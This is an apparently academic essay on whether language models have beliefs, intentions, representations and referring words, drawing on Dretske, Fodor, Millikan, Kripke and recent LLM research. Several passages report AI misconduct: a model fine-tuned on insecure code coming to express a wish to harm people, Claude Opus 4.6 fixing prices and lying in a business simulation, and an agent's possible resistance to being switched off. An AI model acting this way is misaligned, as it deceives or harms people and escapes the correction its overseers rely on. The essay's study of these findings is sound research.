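People use their understanding of others mainly to decide what to do. In *Doing Things with Words*, Lombardi and Lenci (2025) tested this in 200 simulated situations. They used Concordia, a program in which a language model plays each character and another copy of the model, the Game Master, works out the result of each action, as in a role-playing game.

In one situation, a speaker asks a listener, "Can you open the window?" when the window's handle is broken. If the speaker doesn't know it's broken, she is asking the listener to open the window. If both know, and each knows that the other knows, she is more likely to be asking whether the window still opens. The researchers varied what each character knew and had the model choose the listener's next action from four options. Other situations involved indirect suggestions, refusals and threats, or sarcasm and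 other irony.

The model often chose the wrong action, and stating what the characters knew about each other's beliefs did not consistently help. The effects it generated for these actions also fitted the situation poorly, with average ratings of at most 2.11 out of 5. Lombardi and Lenci conclude that earlier successes on false-belief tests may have come from statistical associations in the training text.

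That conclusion is broader than the evidence. The researchers describe the model as GPT-4, but they ran GPT-4o-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, in November 2024. The same model also rated coherence. Two people checked its ratings, and the researchers acknowledge the risk of circular reasoning. Some of the situations also don't require the listener to think about the speaker's mind. A listener who knows that the handle is broken can say so regardless of what the speaker believes, and one who doesn't know will try the window. If the model failed in these situations, it had trouble keeping to what its own character knew, which is a more basic problem than misjudging someone else's beliefs. The study is still good evidence that this model did not reliably turn information about beliefs into suitable actions, and it fits the gap that GPT-3.5 showed between Noor's beliefs and her behaviour.

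### Modelling many writers without being one

Andreas denies that the encyclopedia network is an agent with something to communicate. It contradicts itself because it has no view of its own about the statements. It can write like an A-type author in one article and a B-type author in the next.

*Simulators* (2022), an essay by a pseudonymous writer called janus, distinguishes a network trained to predict text, which it calls a simulator, from the characters and processes that appear in the network's output, which it calls simulacra. It compares the simulator to the laws of physics. The same laws govern a student who passes an exam and one who fails it, but the result is evidence about the student rather than the laws. Similarly, a language model may answer a question wrongly only because the prompt called for a character who would get it wrong. The essay's "prediction orthogonality thesis"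 holds that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of competence, up to the limit of its own ability.

Gwern Branwen has described GPT roughly as an agent with one goal, which is to play its roles well. janus objects that an agent with this goal should try to make future text easier to predict and resist being switched off. Pretraining doesn't encourage either behavior, because the network only predicts existing documents and the text it writes has no effect on its training. This argument is good for pretraining but weaker for current assistants, because post-training rewards a network for the text it generates.

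In a 2023 paper in *Nature*, Murray Shanahan and two colleagues recommended saying that a chatbot plays the role of a character, so that people can use everyday words such as "believes" without assuming that the system is like a person. One of their examples is the game of twenty questions, in which a person playing fairly thinks of an object and keeps it in mind. A chatbot may say that it has thought of an object when it has only narrowed down the possibilities. If the user asks for the answer, then goes back and asks again, the chatbot may name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies.

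The encyclopedia network does the same with its authors. Before it writes anything, all three types are equally likely. If it writes a statement from set A, an A-type author becomes more likely, which affects the next statement. A human author has her beliefs before she writes, whereas the network's author type is determined as it writes. Andreas notes that the effect on later text can be the same.

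### Persona vectors

In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere extracted what they call persona vectors, which represent character traits, much as Karvonen had extracted a vector for the skill of chess players. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that they subtract one average from another, as Karvonen did, but need only a plain-language description of the trait to begin. Developers can use the vector to strengthen or weaken the trait. They can also detect changes in a model's character by measuring how far the network's activity points in the vector's direction.

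Chen and colleagues found such vectors for evil, flattery and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and further training could shift a model along these vectors. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) reports that the vector for evil breaks down into more specific features, including ones for insults and psychological manipulation. These features also respond to pretraining text on those subjects. This suggests that the network represents the assistant with concepts it learned from text about people. But the vector for a trait may also include whatever regularly accompanies the trait, such as shorter sentences or a hostile tone.

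### Post-training as the choice of a character

Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, use these ideas to explain how AI assistants come about. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many kinds of characters, including real people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Users mostly interact with this character, so its traits should predict how the system will behave. They say others proposed the idea earlier, and they are unsure how complete it is.

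Their best evidence is that training can have unexpectedly wide effects. When Jan Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code without telling the user, it also began to express a desire to harm people. The only obvious link between the two behaviours is that a person who secretly sabotages code is more likely to be malicious. On this account, training a network on an answer raises the probability it assigns to the Assistant being the kind of character who would give that answer.

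In a made-up example of such an inference, the network gives a 1% probability to a malicious Assistant, which hides a flaw in half of its programs, and 99% to a helpful one, which leaves a flaw in 1% of them by accident. After one flawed program, Bayes' rule raises the probability of malice to 34%, and after two, to 96%. If the user had asked for flawed code, perhaps for a lesson on security, and either character would comply 90% of the time, the flawed programs would provide no evidence of malice, and the probability would stay at 1%. Researchers have found this pattern in real models. When they trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the models did not become broadly malicious.

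Other researchers looked for representations of characters inside the network. Miles Wang and colleagues found a feature in GPT-4o that strongly controlled this kind of malice. It was also active on quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary documents. Christina Lu and colleagues found a direction in language models' activations that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters. This direction already existed in the pretrained versions of the models, where it seemed to represent helpful, professional people.

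*Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) tests a more specific prediction from psychotherapy. The psychiatrist Aaron Beck held that a single core belief, such as being worthless or unlovable, affects a person on several levels, including how she reacts, what she notices, how she explains events and whether she tries. The study trained ten models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, only on short reactions that someone with one of six core beliefs might have. Their answers to a questionnaire written by clinicians then moved towards that belief by 14 to 24 percentage points on every level not covered in training. Neither a more positive or negative tone nor similarity to the training text fully explained the change.

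We would expect this if the models inferred a kind of person from her reactions and then answered as she would. They must have learned something about how such reactions go together, probably from text by and about people. This alone does not show that a model now believes it is worthless.

The persona account can explain failures too easily. When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. People rarely behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network failed to simulate a consistent character because it predicted both that the Assistant would know arithmetic and that it would answer "no" to apparent trick questions. That may be right, but if every inhuman mistake counts as a failed simulation of a human-like character, few mistakes could count against the account. The results on insecure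 code are more useful as a test, because the account predicts which changes to the prompt should stop the malice from spreading.

### Whether a modelled intention is a real one

A novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting to kill anyone. By analogy, a network can represent a writer's intention to deceive without intending to deceive. Perhaps a model of an intention is no more an intention than a computer model of a storm is a storm.

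*Are language models rational?* (2024) argues that even if a network's internal states represent the world, they may not be beliefs, because minds also contain other kinds of representation. A person can represent rain by imagining it or by supposing it for the sake of argument. On this view, a belief differs from these in being correct if it is true and incorrect if it is false. The encyclopedia network seems to be subject to a different standard, which is whether it predicts what an author will write. When it predicts that an A-type author will write that elephants are small, and she does, it has made no mistake, even though elephants are large.

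Those who defend attributing intentions reply that some simulations produce the real thing. A computer that simulates a pocket calculator, for example, gives real answers to real sums. If an intention is whatever selects actions, based on beliefs, to bring something about, then a state that selects a network's output in this way may count as an intention, even if it began as a model of someone else's. Andreas similarly defines a belief as a part of an agent's internal state that depends closely on what the agent has observed, and a desire as a part that affects what the agent does but does not depend on those observations. He says that when language models simulate an agent, they have beliefs and goals only in the sense that a robot's planning software does.

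The comparison with the novelist also fails in one respect, because she has aims of her own, such as finishing the chapter, and doesn't act on the murderer's. A pretrained network has no obvious aims apart from those of its characters, and developers now connect assistants to tools that carry out what the character decides. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation where Claude Opus 4.6 ran a business and had to maximise profits. It agreed with other sellers to fix prices and lied to reduce its costs. If a network's model of a character selects such steps because of their expected results, it functions much as an intention does in a person.

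How far this reply succeeds depends on what the state can do. The sentiment neuron sets the tone of a review, but nobody has shown that it would lead the network to try a different argument if the first one failed to persuade a reader. People's intentions normally have this flexibility, and they last from one occasion to the next. The encyclopedia network's author lasts only until the end of the article. An assistant's character is more stable, because post-training keeps selecting the same one, so the case for calling its aims intentions is stronger. If a speaker's words refer only when she intends them to, as some theories hold, then whether a system has intentions also affects whether its words refer.

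Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about what has the intention. At one extreme, the network is an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has hidden goals of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. One of their results fits neither view neatly. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a text in which a user says that a coin will decide between two tasks, heads for a probability puzzle and tails for a plan to poison a city's water, and asked it to continue the user's words rather than answer as the Assistant. It continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Over many such pairs of tasks, the pretrained version typically gave the two outcomes about equal probability. The Assistant's preferences had apparently spread to text in another person's voice, although post-training may simply have made harmful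 subjects less probable everywhere.

They also describe a case between the two extremes, in which a network has learned when to switch characters. Suppose a developer rewards an assistant for keeping users in conversation. The network might learn to change to another character whenever a user seems bored. The system as a whole would then behave as if it wanted long conversations, even if none of the characters did. In that case, a complete description of every character's beliefs and desires would leave out this aim.

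## When does an internal state represent the world and not just the text?

Suppose a network trained on diaries has an internal state, R, that is high when an entry suggests rain and low when it doesn't. R correlates with the words in the entry and, since diarists mostly get the weather right, with the weather too. A probe could therefore predict either one from R. Intervening on R doesn't show which one it represents, because raising R would make "umbrella" more likely in both cases.

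A diary doesn't match the world when the diarist is mistaken or lies. Suppose it rains on 300 days out of 1,000. The diarist reports rain on 285 of them, and also on 35 dry days when she wants an excuse for staying home. The internal state R is high whenever she reports rain. On those 35 days, R is wrong if it represents the weather but right if it represents what she wrote. Philosophers asked similar questions about brains long before language models existed, and the debate about neural networks draws on three of their answers.

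### Dretske on information

In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), the American philosopher Fred Dretske tried to explain content in terms of information. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

p(s is F | r, k) = 1

where k is what the receiver already knows, and k alone leaves the probability below 1. Smoke carries the information that there is a fire in any place where only fires produce smoke.

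R is high on 320 days, and it rained on 285 of these, so p(rain | R is high) is about 0.89. By Dretske's definition, R does not carry the information that it rained, even on the days when it did. But R is high only when the diarist reports rain, so it does carry the information that she reported rain and, on this account, is about the text.

A lower threshold, such as 0.85, would let R carry information about rain, but Dretske insisted on 1 because he thought information should survive being passed along a chain, as a photocopy of a photocopy still shows the original page. If each link only has to be 85% reliable, a chain of several links may be much less reliable than that.

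*Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025) points out that information, under the strict definition, is always true, while a representation may be false. To allow for error, Dretske said that a state's content is whatever it carried information about during a period of learning. The state keeps that content afterwards, even when something else triggers it. Critics objected that there is no clear point at which an animal stops learning. A network has one, because engineers usually fix its settings when training ends. But this doesn't solve the problem for R, because the training diaries also contained false reports.

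### Fodor on error

The philosopher Jerry Fodor called the underlying difficulty the disjunction problem. If both horses and cows on dark nights make someone think "horse", the thought correlates best with the category "horse or cow on a dark night". If the thought meant that, it would be correct in both cases, and nobody could mistake a cow for a horse. Likewise, if R meant whatever it correlated with best, it would mean "rain or a false report of rain" and could never be wrong.

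Fodor proposed a solution in *Psychosemantics* (1987) and developed it in *A Theory of Content* (1990). A cow in the dark causes the thought only because horses do. If horses didn't cause it, the cow wouldn't either, but horses would still cause it if nobody ever mistook a cow for a horse. Fodor called this relation asymmetric dependence and took it to show that the thought means "horse".

The test at first seems to show that R represents the weather. False reports of rain raise R only because true ones do, since nobody could lie about rain with a word that people didn't use for rain. True reports would raise R even if nobody lied. On this reading, R means rain and misrepresents the weather on the 35 dry days.

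But if we compare rain with words, the same test gives the opposite answer, that R means the words. Rain affects R only through what people write, so if words stopped raising R, rain would stop raising it too. Words could still raise R without any rain, for instance if a researcher in a desert typed "it poured all day".

Fodor faced a version of this problem with sight, because a horse we see affects our thoughts only through patterns of light on the retina. He replied that these patterns are too varied and open-ended to be what a thought about a horse means. This reply works for R only if equally varied texts raise it, such as mentions of puddles, an abandoned cricket match or a ruined picnic, perhaps in several languages. If an experimenter found that they did, this would count against the idea that R merely detects the word "rain", although a critic could still say that R detects texts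 from which a reader would infer rain.

### Millikan on function

In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), the philosopher Ruth Millikan based her account of representation on function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and had offspring. She thought a representation's content depends on how the rest of the system uses it. When a beaver slaps the water with its tail, other beavers dive. The slap means danger because diving helped earlier beavers when there was danger. It would mean danger even if most slaps were false alarms, so on her account R's 89% reliability doesn't rule out its being a representation.

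Training takes the place of natural selection in a network. It kept R because later layers used R to make words like "umbrella" more likely, which lowered the penalty for wrong predictions. R can improve the predictions even when no rain fell, because a diarist who lies about rain will often keep up the lie and mention her wet shoes. This suggests that for R to work, she only has to go on writing as if it had rained, in which case a false report doesn't make R wrong.

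Someone who thinks R represents rain can accept the same training history but reply that Millikan looks to the usual explanation of past successes. On 285 of the 320 days, the diarist reported rain and later mentioned her umbrella because it had rained. If that explanation determines what R represents, then R represents rain, and on the other 35 days it is wrong but sometimes useful.

Philosophers disagree in a similar way about what a toad's perceptual state represents when the toad sees a fly. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes Karen Neander's view that the state represents something small, dark and moving. On Millikan's approach, it represents food, because snapping helped earlier toads only when they caught something to eat. On both views, the state represents something in the world and not on the retina, which makes sense because a toad has to catch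 an actual fly. A pretrained network only has to predict the next token correctly, so it is less clear that its states represent anything beyond the text.

### The vector grounding problem

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) apply theories of this kind to language models. Harnad had asked how symbols could be about anything other than more symbols. Coelho Mollo and Millière similarly ask whether and how the vectors inside a network could be about things outside language, regardless of how people interpret them. They first distinguish five relations that researchers call grounding.

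| Kind of grounding | What it connects "dog" to |
|---|---|
| Referential | Dogs |
| Sensorimotor | Representations of how dogs look, sound and feel |
| Relational | Other words, such as "pet" and "furry" |
| Communicative | What another speaker means by "dog" |
| Epistemic | Facts about dogs in a store of knowledge |

Coelho Mollo and Millière think that only referential grounding solves the problem. The other four kinds of grounding connect a representation to other representations, which also need a connection to things in the world, such as dogs. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a partial exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may be just their effect on inferences.

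"The Vector Grounding Problem" (Mollo and Millière) sets two main conditions for referential grounding. A state must carry information about something in the world through a chain of causes, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information. The system must also use the state because of the information it carries. Unlike Dretske, Mollo and Millière don't require the state to guarantee that what it indicates is true.

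The condition about selection is meant to explain error. Some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges. Certain illusions activate them where there is no edge, and we can call this a mistake because the neurons have failed to do what evolution selected them for. If they had no function, their activity would only be an effect of whatever caused it and couldn't be a mistake.

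Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models can meet the condition about information because people observe the world and write about it. The models' connection to the world is indirect, but so is most people's connection to enriched uranium, which they know about only from others.

The condition about selection is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, which concerns only language. But they think the model can acquire further functions that it performs by predicting tokens, such as describing a situation accurately.

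Their clearest case is post-training. Suppose the people who compare a model's answers always prefer the more accurate one. If a state survives this training because it helps produce true answers, it acquires a function that depends on the facts. The model doesn't have to be right every time, since a state can have a function and sometimes fail to perform it.

They are more cautious about pretraining. Any situation can be described in many ways, so a network can often predict text more efficiently by tracking the situation than by memorising descriptions. They think this may be enough for grounding in limited domains with strict rules, as with Othello-GPT and its board, but they don't claim the same for pretraining on text in general. They also hold that images and a robot body are neither necessary nor sufficient for grounding.

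*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), the peer-reviewed version, keeps both conditions.

### Identical networks with different histories

The emphasis on history has a strange consequence, which Coelho Mollo and Millière accept. If an engineer gave a new network random settings that happened to match a trained model's exactly, the two networks would answer every prompt in the same way. But only the trained one would represent anything, because nothing selected the other's states. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that even brief further training would begin to give the untrained network's states functions.

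No probe or intervention could distinguish these networks. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right, researchers can't establish what a network's states represent from experiments on its activity alone, and they also need to know how training produced those states.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately separate grounding from understanding. They suggest that a network's states can represent things without understanding them, just as a neuron can represent an edge without understanding anything about edges.

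### Does pretraining select only for predicting tokens?

The penalty in pretraining depends only on tokens. *Are language models rational?* starts its argument against belief from a similar point, but it allows that the states pretraining produces may still represent the world.

Training a model to predict tokens doesn't imply that its internal states can only be about tokens. Natural selection favours whatever increases reproduction, but the function of hearts is still to pump blood, and the function of some neurons is to detect edges. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024), Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reply similarly to arguments that language models don't have beliefs. They point out that tracking the truth may help a model predict text, as it helps organisms survive, and conclude that whether a model does so is an empirical question.

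This reply shows that R could have the function of tracking rain, but not that it does. To find out, we need to know what happened in training when the diary misreported the weather. If the diarist always keeps up her lies, a network predicts her entries better by tracking the weather she claims than the actual weather. If she sometimes forgets and mentions hanging the washing out to dry, tracking both helps. Only the second kind of diary would lead training to favor a state that stays low when she falsely reports rain.

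Some evidence suggests that models can distinguish a fact from what someone believes about it. Zhu and colleagues found parts of Mistral-7B that distinguished what was true in a story from what a character believed. But the stories supplied both the facts and the beliefs, so this shows only that the model can distinguish two things a text conveys.

The Othello-GPT experiments don't show whether an internal state that tracks something behind the tokens would follow the world when the text is wrong. A list of legal moves determines the board, so the model's training data contained no false reports. In the version trained on random games, a program generated the moves, and there was no physical board that the moves could misreport.

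### What human raters reward

Post-training seems to provide a standard outside the text, but Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that this is enough to make a model's states about something. He thinks it would be odd for a relatively marginal procedure to make that difference, since it isn't why language models are so impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that whether a system's states are about something is a separate matter from how impressive the system is. Very simple organisms have states that are about something, so a small amount of training could give a model such states without adding much ability.

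That answers Grindrod's objection, but it also matters what the raters reward. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, points out that theories like Millikan's became credible through cases of animals selected for activities such as feeding and fleeing. A frog that snaps at shadows, for example, goes hungry. Language models are selected for producing suitable language, and in his view their connection to the world is second-hand and comes from the people who rate their answers.

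Suppose raters judge 100 answers about the weather and are wrong about five. A state that tracks what the raters believe leads to the preferred answer 100 times, while one that tracks the weather does so 95 times, so training would slightly favour the state that tracks the raters' beliefs. R could follow those beliefs without following the weather, just as it could follow the diarist's claims. This problem is smaller when a measuring instrument or a program checks the answers instead of people.

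Cojocariu goes further and argues that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from a sufficient mastery of language. This argument relies on his view that grounding is an organism's direct experience of things, which comes before words. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't share that view, but Cojocariu's point about the raters holds without it.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, accepts their general approach but thinks they oversimplify reference by describing it as a representation that "hooks onto" a thing. Telling Paris in France from Paris in Texas, for example, requires a whole profile of descriptions, uses and distinctions. He also wants an explanation of how such a profile becomes a set of numbers that a network can use. On his view, a single number like R would be a poor candidate for representing rain, because its content would depend on how it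 combines with many other states, such as those for clouds, floods and coats. Rhee claims only that language models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on how people use language to deal with the world.

### Harding's three criteria

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding made these ideas testable by proposing three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents a property Z. The pattern must carry information about Z, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the pattern to misrepresent Z. According to *Representation in large language models* (2025), most of Harding's paper is about how to test for this with probes and related methods.

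Karvonen's chess experiment is a good case because the training text did not include the players' ratings. His probe could still tell strong players from weak ones, so the network's internal activity carried information about skill. Subtracting the skill vector made the network play much worse, which suggests that it used this information, although the vector may also have contained other things that go with skill.

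The experiment also produced what looks like a natural error. The probe nearly always classified games with random openings as played by weak players. The network misrepresented Z if Z is the players' skill, since nobody had chosen those moves, but represented it correctly if Z is how weak the moves look. Both properties satisfy the criteria for information and use, and, as with rain and reports of rain, Harding's criteria don't determine which one to choose as Z.

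*Representation in large language models* rejects the criterion of misrepresentation. Harding includes it on the grounds that a correct representation should explain why a system succeeds, and an incorrect one why it fails. The paper objects that the correctness of a representation doesn't explain success or failure by itself. For example, if Karvonen's network correctly detects a weak player, it predicts weak moves and loses, so the same accurate state helps it predict the next move but hurts it in the game. Harding could reply that success depends on the task, but the paper prefers an account of representation that doesn't vary from task to task.

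Information is the easiest of the three criteria to meet, and it can mislead. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a mapping between internal states and the world doesn't show that a model represents the world. Different models may arrange their states similarly even though they respond to different properties of their input.

### Probes for belief

Levinstein and Herrmann found the same difficulty in attempts to read a model's beliefs from its activity. In one of the two methods they examined, researchers train a probe on statements labelled true or false. Levinstein and Herrmann found that such probes can fail on simple variations, such as the same kind of statement with a "not" in it. A probe that detected what the model takes to be true should work on these statements too.

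The other method uses no labels. It looks for a probe that treats a statement and its negation consistently. If the probe gives them probabilities p₊ and p₋, its penalty is

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)²

The first part is zero when the probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when either probability is zero. A probe for truth would do well, because exactly one of the two statements is true.

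Levinstein and Herrmann object that truth isn't the only property that behaves this way. On a dry day when the diarist reported rain, a probe for truth gives "It rained today" a probability of 0 and its negation 1, while a probe for what the diary claims gives 1 and 0. The penalty is zero for both, so consistency can't distinguish what the model believes from what somebody wrote. Adding labels helps only if the examples include enough cases where the two differ.

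They argue that these methods could not reliably measure a model's beliefs even if it had them, but they don't conclude that language models have no beliefs.

### Representation as a useful description

Some philosophers doubt that there is a further fact about what R represents. Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs if we can predict its behaviour well by treating it as having them. For example, the easiest way to predict a chess computer's moves is to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules. Dennett thought that the patterns we pick out this way are real, but he didn't look for anything further that makes an internal state a belief.

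Frances Egan has a related view of representation in cognitive science. She thinks the scientific explanation of a mechanism consists of the mathematical function it computes and how computing that function helps in the mechanism's usual surroundings. Saying that a visual mechanism represents edges, for example, is a gloss that scientists add to connect the computation to what they want to explain. For R, the explanation would be that it combines evidence from earlier words and changes the probabilities of later ones. A researcher who studies the weather might call R a rain state, and one who studies liars might call it a claim state, without disagreeing about what the network computes.

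*Do Large Language Models Advocate for Inferentialism?* (2024) takes the more radical position that truth and reference are parts of the practice of using language, not links to something outside it. It argues that a language model has access to truths about the world only through the people who supply its text and feedback, and that these people can distort the truth, so nothing guarantees that the model's states match the world. This is a good objection to Dretske's original account, which requires certainty. It has less force against Fodor and Millikan, because a state guaranteed to be right could never misrepresent anything.

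Even simple devices seem to qualify as representing the world, which also supports the deflationary views. *Is there a future for AI without representation?* asks whether a thermometer represents temperature by itself or only for someone who reads it. In a comment on a blog post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, Wojciech Kryszak asked how a network differs from control devices, such as those that keep a machine at a steady speed, since engineers choose the internal states of these devices for guiding successful behaviour too. If we accept that such devices represent a little, the claim that a network's states represent the world is much less surprising.

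In the post, Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the best theory of content for networks may differ substantially from theories made for animals. They think it should still separate content from mere correlation, explain error, identify which internal states have content and help predict the results of interventions. Someone who regards "rain" as a convenient label for R can still predict those results, but has more trouble explaining why R is wrong on the 35 dry days and not just different from what a meteorologist would want.

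They also suggest that the contents of a network's states may not match human concepts. R might respond to rain, burst pipes and stories about shipwrecks, because similar words follow all three. "Rain" and "talk of rain" would then both describe what R represents poorly.

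## Do a language model's own words refer to anything?

Suppose a language model writes "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Whatever the model's internal states represent, we can ask whether the word "Peano" in its output refers to anyone. If it refers to the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, the sentence is false, because Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness. If it refers to nobody, the sentence makes no claim that could be false.

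Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models’ Words Refer?*, compare two ways a sentence about Peano might appear. In one, ants crawling through the sand at a picnic leave a trail that happens to look like the sentence. In the other, a logic student, Luke, texts it to a friend. The ants have said nothing, while Luke has said something false about Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the trail or the text message. Their question concerns only the words, because a word might refer even if the model does not refer to anyone as a speaker does.

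### How a name travels

Philosophers long tended to think that a name refers to whatever fits the speaker's beliefs about its bearer. In lectures from 1970, published as *Naming and Necessity*, Saul Kripke proposed instead that someone first gives a person or thing its name, in what he called a baptism. Other people pick up the name and pass it on, and each later use refers to the person or thing first given the name. The baptism is an idealisation, since many words have more complicated origins.

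In 1975 Putnam gave a similar account of words for kinds of thing. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is a different compound, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. Before anyone on either planet knows any chemistry, people on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water". But the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. The beliefs are the same, so the difference has to come from the liquid that people on each planet have been talking about.

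Putnam also pointed out that many people can't tell an elm from a beech. If such a person points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her word "beech" still refers to beeches. She relies on people who know the difference. Philosophers call this kind of view externalism because it holds that reference depends partly on things outside the speaker's mind. It is also the basis of the usual reply to Putnam's permutation argument.

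### One false sentence about Peano

Luke first heard of Peano from a one-sentence article, which read "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". He then repeated the claim in a message. His only substantive belief about Peano is false, though it is true of Gödel. If "Peano" referred to whoever fitted Luke's beliefs, his message would be a true statement about Gödel. It is a false statement about Peano, so something other than those beliefs must connect the name to Peano.

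Luke doesn't need to know even that Peano's contemporaries called him "Peano" in order to refer to him. If they had called both Peano and Gödel "Georg Kreisel", and later generations had introduced the names we use, Luke's belief about the name would be false, but he could still refer to Peano.

Now suppose a model learns from the same article and produces the same sentence. Like Luke, it has never met Peano, believes nothing true about him and couldn't tell him from Gödel. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that these deficiencies don't stop the model's word from referring. The training text consists of words that people used to refer to things, and that history may be enough to make the model's words refer, even if the model has no access to it.

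Whether the model's use of "Peano" refers to Peano depends on whether it belongs to the right kind of chain, and they think that depends on whether the model is part of our speech community. They do not claim to have proved that it is, but they note as initial evidence that models converse in fairly ordinary ways.

They also imagine Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth. His only contact with the outside world is through text, which he exchanges using a screen that responds to his brainwaves. If Izzy learned to use the screen competently, most people would probably accept that he could refer to Peano. This is good evidence that isolation doesn't prevent reference. It is weaker evidence that language models can refer, because Izzy is a human being with desires, such as the desire to get out, which he demands in one of his messages.

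Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, uses Kripke's theory to argue that models can use names and kind terms with their usual reference. Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, finds this strategy needlessly controversial.

### Water and oxygen

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag (2025) denies that a word's history generally explains its reference. He draws on the view that an explanation must show why one thing happened rather than another. An externalist can explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ by saying that H₂O, and not XYZ, was present throughout the word's history on Earth.

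But the externalist also has to explain why "water" refers to H₂O and not to oxygen. Whenever people named, drank or pointed at water, oxygen was there too, so the history of contact with the two substances is the same. Relying on chemists doesn't solve the problem, because they also encounter oxygen whenever they encounter water. Chemists also don't always use the word for the same substance. For a warm water bath, a chemist will accept anything that is mostly H₂O with a normal mix of isotopes, but in an isotope-sensitive experiment she means something narrower.

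A defender of Mandelkern and Linzen can reply that this problem concerns how "water" first got its referent, not how later users borrow it. Something made early speakers' word refer to the liquid rather than to one of its ingredients, perhaps their interest in what they drank and washed with. That interest is also part of the word's history, so a model could inherit the referent it fixed. Ostertag's objection works only against an account of that history that leaves out what people had in mind. He calls such an account "naïve externalism" and acknowledges that Mandelkern and Linzen do not explicitly endorse it.

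But if the first speakers' intentions matter, later speakers' intentions may matter too. Kripke thought that anyone who receives a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she heard it from. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could refer if models can have such intentions, or if reference doesn't require them, but he has doubts about both.

### Whether words refer or people do

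Baggio and Murphy (2024), in *On the referential capacity of language models*, object that names such as "Peano" are a narrow class of words. The word "democracy" has a history, but that history did not begin with an object. "Here" and "us" depend on where the speaker is and whom she has in mind, and a language model has no obvious location. They also note that the GPT-4 tokeniser splits "motionlessness" into "motion" and "lessness", and that such pieces need not have a history of use.

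These points limit the claim but don't refute it. If "Peano" refers when a model writes it, then the view that no word from a model can refer is wrong, even if "democracy" doesn't refer. The objection about tokens also seems to prove too much. A photocopier responds only to light and dark patches, but the words on its copies are still words.

The deeper disagreement is about where meaning is. Baggio and Murphy are internalists, who think a word works like an instruction to a person's mind, for example to bring certain concepts together. On their view, words on a screen don't refer to anything, and people refer by using them, as the philosopher P. F. Strawson argued in 1950. Luke's message and the ants' trail have the same shapes, but a reader assumes Luke, unlike the ants, meant something by them.

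Baggio and Murphy imagine a model trained only on ant trails that accidentally spelled out English sentences, which becomes as fluent and accurate as one trained on Wikipedia. They consider it fairly obvious that such a model would have no philosophical significance. But if the trails happened to match Wikipedia letter for letter, the two models could be identical inside. Anyone who thinks that only the Wikipedia model could say something false about Peano must look for the difference in their histories, as externalists do. An internalist can avoid this conclusion by denying that either model says anything until someone reads its output.

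Baggio and Murphy recognise a problem with that denial. If a model writes that Peano taught in Bologna, we want to be able to say that this is false, and not merely false on some reader's interpretation. They suggest that the output could be *about* Peano without referring to him, because it is about whatever it would be about if a person had written it. This concedes a good deal, because if we can check the sentence against the facts of Peano's life, we already have much of what people want from reference.

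### The argument that outputs are meaningless

The most sweeping objection comes from Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The outputs of a language model have literal meanings only if certain kinds of intentions determine those meanings.
2. Language models cannot plausibly have intentions of these kinds.
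3. Therefore, the outputs of language models are meaningless.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita mistakes a cricket bat stuck in a window for the animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat. They think most people would still judge that she said something false. If so, the meaning of "bat" depended on her intention, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

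Hattiangadi and Schoubye extend this point to all words. Any string of marks could have any number of meanings, and even the conventions people actually use vary. "There is something in the boot" may be about a car in Britain but is about footwear in Canada. They think a speaker's attitudes must tie her words to one set of conventions. These attitudes can be implicit, so a child can have them without knowing what a convention is.

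They accept that Luke can refer to Peano despite his false beliefs, but deny that the history of the name is enough for him to do so. In Kripke's example, someone hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to his pet aardvark. His use of the name traces back to the emperor, but he is no longer talking about the emperor. Someone who picks up a name from others must therefore intend to use it with the same reference. Luke does this implicitly, because his concept of Peano came from the article and is the reason he writes the name.

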